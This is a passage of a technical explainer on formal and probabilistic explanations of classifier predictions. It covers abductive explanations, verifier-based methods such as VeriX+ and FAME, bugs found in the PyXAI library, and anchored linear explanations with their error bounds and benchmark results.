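These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Ignatiev and colleagues were explaining boosted trees in 2019, and Marques-Silva (2026) reports in *Trustable Explainable AI* that better encodings and solvers have since allowed fairly complex tree ensembles to be explained. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. According to Koriche and colleagues, it is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for random forests and neural networks, and the class $\Sigma_2^p$ is generally believed to contain harder problems than NP. The search has to cover the possible sets, and checking each one is already hard.

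The solver also needs a description of the domain. Ruling out impossible applicants can shorten an explanation, as in the earlier example where nobody had both high income and high debt. But if such a constraint is false, the guarantee fails for the people it wrongly excludes.

An applicant usually can't run any of these checks because the lender keeps its model secret. Sample-based explanations, which nuSHAP uses for complex models, require only queries to the model, but their guarantee covers only the inputs in the sample.

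### Guarantees near the instance

Marques-Silva writes that the first experiments on unrestricted abductive explanations for neural networks appeared in 2019, and that he has seen no improvement since. One response is to train networks that are easier for solvers to analyze. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), Kar, Lorini and Masquelier used solvers to explain networks whose weights take only two or three values. The networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons, and the best classified 92% of images of the ten digits correctly.

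Most recent work instead limits the guarantee to a ball around the instance. In a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, each feature may change by at most $\varepsilon$. A set $S$ is then sufficient if

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - v_i| \le \varepsilon:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } f(x) = f(v)$$

This is still a worst-case guarantee, but over a smaller domain. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least £50,000, and an applicant earns £60,000. If incomes may vary by £5,000, the empty set of features is sufficient, because nobody in the ball is refused. If they may vary by £15,000, the explanation must include income. An empty explanation therefore means that no change within the ball affects the decision, but the model may still use the features.

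Security researchers call a counterexample in a small ball an adversarial example, so explainers can use existing neural network verifiers, as *VeriX* (2022) does. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX makes one verification query per feature, or 2,500 for a 50-by-50-pixel image. VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), produces smaller explanations in less time, partly by testing batches of features together.

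Bassan and Katz developed other ways to reduce the computation in 2023, though Boumazouza and colleagues describe the resulting method as much slower than VeriX+. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues replaced the network with a smaller one, built so that any set of features sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the explanation is too long, they make the small network more detailed and try again, shortening the explanation until it is minimal for the original network.

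FAME frees many pixels at once by bounding their combined effect. For each rival class, it computes a linear upper limit on how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score within the ball. Suppose the limit starts at −2, so the rival is at least two points behind, and freeing any one of 200 pixels raises the limit by at most 0.01. Freeing all 200 then raises it to at most zero, so the rival's score still can't exceed the predicted class's. FAME frees as many pixels as it can while keeping the limit for every rival class at or below zero, then computes tighter limits and repeats.

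Because the limits are conservative, FAME may keep pixels it could have freed. An exact verifier can remove them afterwards. Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on a laptop-class processor, using handwritten digits with a radius of 0.05 and traffic signs with a radius of 0.01. The table gives the average number of pixels and time per explanation.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
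|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, and 25 times faster on the fourth, but its explanations were longer on the third. The averages exclude images that keep the same label under every change within the ball.

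The explanations are still long. For the convolutional digit network, the shortest ones fix 114 of 784 pixels on average. They guarantee the label only if none of the other 670 pixels changes by more than 5% of the full brightness range. A user can look at the 114 pixels as a picture, which is easier than reading a rule with 114 conditions, but the picture doesn't show what the network would predict if someone erased the rest of the image.

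Boumazouza and colleagues also explained predictions by ResNet-2B, a deeper network from a verification competition, on small colour photos from CIFAR-10. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. Exact verification was infeasible at this depth, so the explanations are provably sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. Such networks are still far smaller than the Inception network, for which LIME took ten minutes to explain a prediction in 2016.

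### What if the software is wrong?

A proof about a model can be wrong if the program that produced it has bugs. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Huang, Izza, Marques-Silva and colleagues examined PyXAI, a library that computes explanations for tree-based models. They found that some of its explanations were not sufficient and many more were not minimal.

PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug in their reply, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. When equal numbers of trees in a random forest voted for each label, PyXAI applied the tie-breaking rule incorrectly, so some of its explanations were wrong. They say such cases seem infrequent and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1.

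The developers attribute the other discrepancies mainly to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model approves a medication for anyone over 5 who is either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the usual definition gives one abductive explanation, "age is 25". PyXAI uses the conditions in the model's trees and finds two explanations, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Under the usual definition, the second isn't minimal because age alone is enough. But it also applies to an unvaccinated 40-year-old, whom "age is 25" doesn't cover.

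They add that PyXAI needs a description of how its conditions are related. Without one, the solver may consider a patient who is over 30 but not over 5. Some of the reported errors disappeared when the developers supplied this information.

This seems a fair defence against the charge of non-minimality, since we can only test a program against the definition it is meant to implement. But users also need to know which definition that is. The tie-breaking error is more serious, because it produced false guarantees. An independent program can check with a single solver call whether a reported set is sufficient, and ordinary queries can also expose an error.

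### Allowing some exceptions

Abductive explanations become much shorter if we allow a few exceptions. A probabilistic explanation is a set of features whose values, when fixed, preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability $\tau$. Anchors estimates this probability, called precision, by sampling. Koriche and colleagues use the term "relevance error" for the probability that the prediction changes. Their two-condition loan rule holds for 98% of matching applicants, so its relevance error is 2%.

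Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, settle for sets from which no single feature can be removed without the precision falling below $\tau$. Even finding these takes more care than before, because fixing another feature can lower the precision. For our original applicant, with all eight combinations equally likely, fixing income gives a precision of 3/4, and also fixing the missing guarantor lowers it to 1/2.

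Suppose we require a precision of 0.7 and try freeing income, debt and the guarantor in that order. Freeing income gives a precision of 1/2, so we fix it again, and the same happens with debt. Freeing the guarantor gives 1, so it stays free. After one pass, {income, debt} remains fixed, although {income} alone would now meet the requirement. We therefore have to retest the features we fixed earlier. Even when no single feature can be freed, freeing several at once might still work.

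Finding the best set of at most $k$ features is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. NP refers to the search for a good set, and PP to counting, such as deciding whether most of the inputs that match a set get the same prediction. The problem is at least as hard as choosing values for some variables of a logical formula so that most assignments of the others make it true.

The proof turns that problem into one about explanations. For each variable whose value we have to choose, the network gets two features, one "yes" in the instance and the other "no". Fixing the first means choosing "true" for the variable, and fixing the second means choosing "false". If the two features in any pair disagree, the network's output is effectively random, so only inputs where every pair agrees can shift the majority. A set of fixed features then preserves the prediction more than half the time only if the corresponding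 choices make the formula true for most assignments. A further step changes the threshold from one half to any chosen $\tau$.

Koriche and colleagues report that approximating the smallest set is also NP-hard, for neural networks and even for decision trees. The result applies to finding a set guaranteed to be within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha > 0$, where $d$ is the number of features. When $\alpha$ is small, this factor is close to $d$, so an efficient method can't guarantee much better than listing all the features.

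Numerical outputs need a different definition. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing those features keeps the average output close to the prediction. But averages can hide large differences. If an applicant is rated 0.6 and matching applicants get 0.2 or 1.0 equally often, the average is exactly 0.6, so the set counts as sufficient. Koriche and colleagues use squared differences, which can't cancel out in this way.

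### A bound for linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues extend probabilistic explanations from sets of features to linear models. Their explanation has at most $k$ nonzero weights, counting any intercept. It must also give the instance exactly the same score as the black box does, a requirement they call anchoring.

The explanation's relevance error is the average squared difference between the black box's output for the instance and its outputs for inputs that get the same score from the explanation as the instance does. These inputs usually share the instance's values for the $k$ features, though inputs with different values can sometimes get the same score because the weights cancel. The difference is scaled so that, for yes-or-no decisions, the relevance error is the share of these inputs that the black box labels differently from the instance.

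Minimising this error is also NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, which is an average over the whole neighbourhood and easy to estimate from queries. They prove that

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets how tightly the neighbourhood surrounds the instance, as in the first section. Each feature keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, independently of the others.

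To see why the bound holds, we can explain our original applicant's approval with income alone, so $k$ is 1. The surrogate approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. If each feature changes with probability 0.1, 90% of neighbours have a high income. The surrogate wrongly approves the 9% of these that the lender refuses, which is 8.1% of all neighbours. It also wrongly refuses the 1% of all neighbours who have a low income and a guarantor. The fidelity error is therefore 9.1%.

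The relevance error concerns only the high-income neighbours. If all of the surrogate's errors were among them, its error rate there would be 9.1% divided by 0.9, or 10.1%, so the rate can't be higher than that. The actual rate is 9%. With $k$ features, at least a share $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ of the neighbourhood matches the instance on all of them, so we divide by that share instead of 0.9.

This argument requires anchoring because the surrogate gives all the matching inputs the same score as the instance. If that score differs from the black box's prediction for the instance, the surrogate's error no longer measures how far the black box's outputs for the matching inputs are from that prediction.

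The table shows the factor for explanations with five weights, and what it implies if the fidelity error is 0.05.

| $\sigma$ | Chance that each feature changes | Factor for $k=5$ | Limit on the relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | none (the formula gives 1.6) |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 | 0.06 |

The bound is much more useful for narrow neighbourhoods, but we then learn less from it about inputs that differ from the instance in many features. It also works in only one direction, since a low relevance error doesn't guarantee a low fidelity error. A surrogate that gives half a point each for high income and low debt has a relevance error of zero, because those two features force approval. In the neighbourhood where each feature changes with probability 0.1, its fidelity error is 0.046, so the bound guarantees only that its relevance error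 is at most 0.057. Minimising the fidelity error can therefore lead us to miss a perfect explanation.

The bound helps when we are searching for a set of features. There are over 850,000 ways to choose five features out of 42, and a single sample from the neighbourhood lets us compare the fidelity errors of all of them. For one given set, we don't need the bound, because we can estimate the relevance error directly by sampling, as Anchors does with precision.

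### How well does it work?

Koriche and colleagues search for explanations with either an exact optimiser, which finds the best explanation for the sample if it has enough time, or iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly improves the weights and then keeps only the few that matter most, adjusted so that the explanation remains anchored. They compared both methods with LIME and with MAPLE, which uses a random forest to determine which samples count as close to the instance. They tested neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten instances each, 5,000 samples per explanation and $\sigma = 1$.

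LIME missed the black box's score in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is enough to reverse the label. MAPLE missed the score in 84% of cases and often used far more than five features, with an average of 598 on the largest dataset. Koriche and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison of relevance errors. Here are the averages for six of the datasets:

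| Dataset | Exact optimiser | Iterative thresholding | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| Compas | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 |
| California housing | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Medical charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

LIME had a larger relevance error than the exact optimiser on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. More samples didn't help. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME did worse with 100,000 samples than their methods did with 100. LIME doesn't aim to minimise this error, so the comparison favours methods that do. But someone who reads a list of five features may well assume that similar inputs with the same five values get the same prediction, and the relevance error measures how often that assumption is wrong. On Nomao, the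 assumption was wrong more than a fifth of the time even for the best method.

Iterative thresholding took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation, even with 1,652 features. The exact optimiser proved that it had found the best explanation in every case with up to 69 features, but in only two of the 60 cases with 149 or more.

The full guarantee for iterative thresholding requires far more queries than the experiments used. For the adult data, getting within 0.01 with 95% probability would take about $10^{11}$ samples, but in practice the relevance error stopped improving at about 5,000. The bound also allows the relevance error to be 4.8 times the fidelity error, while the measured ratio was never more than 2 for either of the new methods. The theoretical bounds are therefore very conservative, and the evidence that 5,000 samples are enough is experimental.

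### Guarantees and access

The table compares the main options. "Internals" means that the explainer needs the model's structure and weights.

| Explanation | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | the fixed features force the prediction | every input in the stated domain | internals |
| Abductive explanation within a ball | the fixed features force the prediction | every input within the chosen distance | internals |
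| Sample-based abductive explanation | the rule has no exception | the inputs in the sample | queries |
| Probabilistic explanation | the prediction stays the same with at least the chosen probability | matching inputs, on average over a distribution | internals for an exact probability, queries for an estimate |
| Anchored linear explanation | the relevance error is below a limit, with high probability over the sampling | inputs with the same surrogate score, on average over the neighbourhood | queries |
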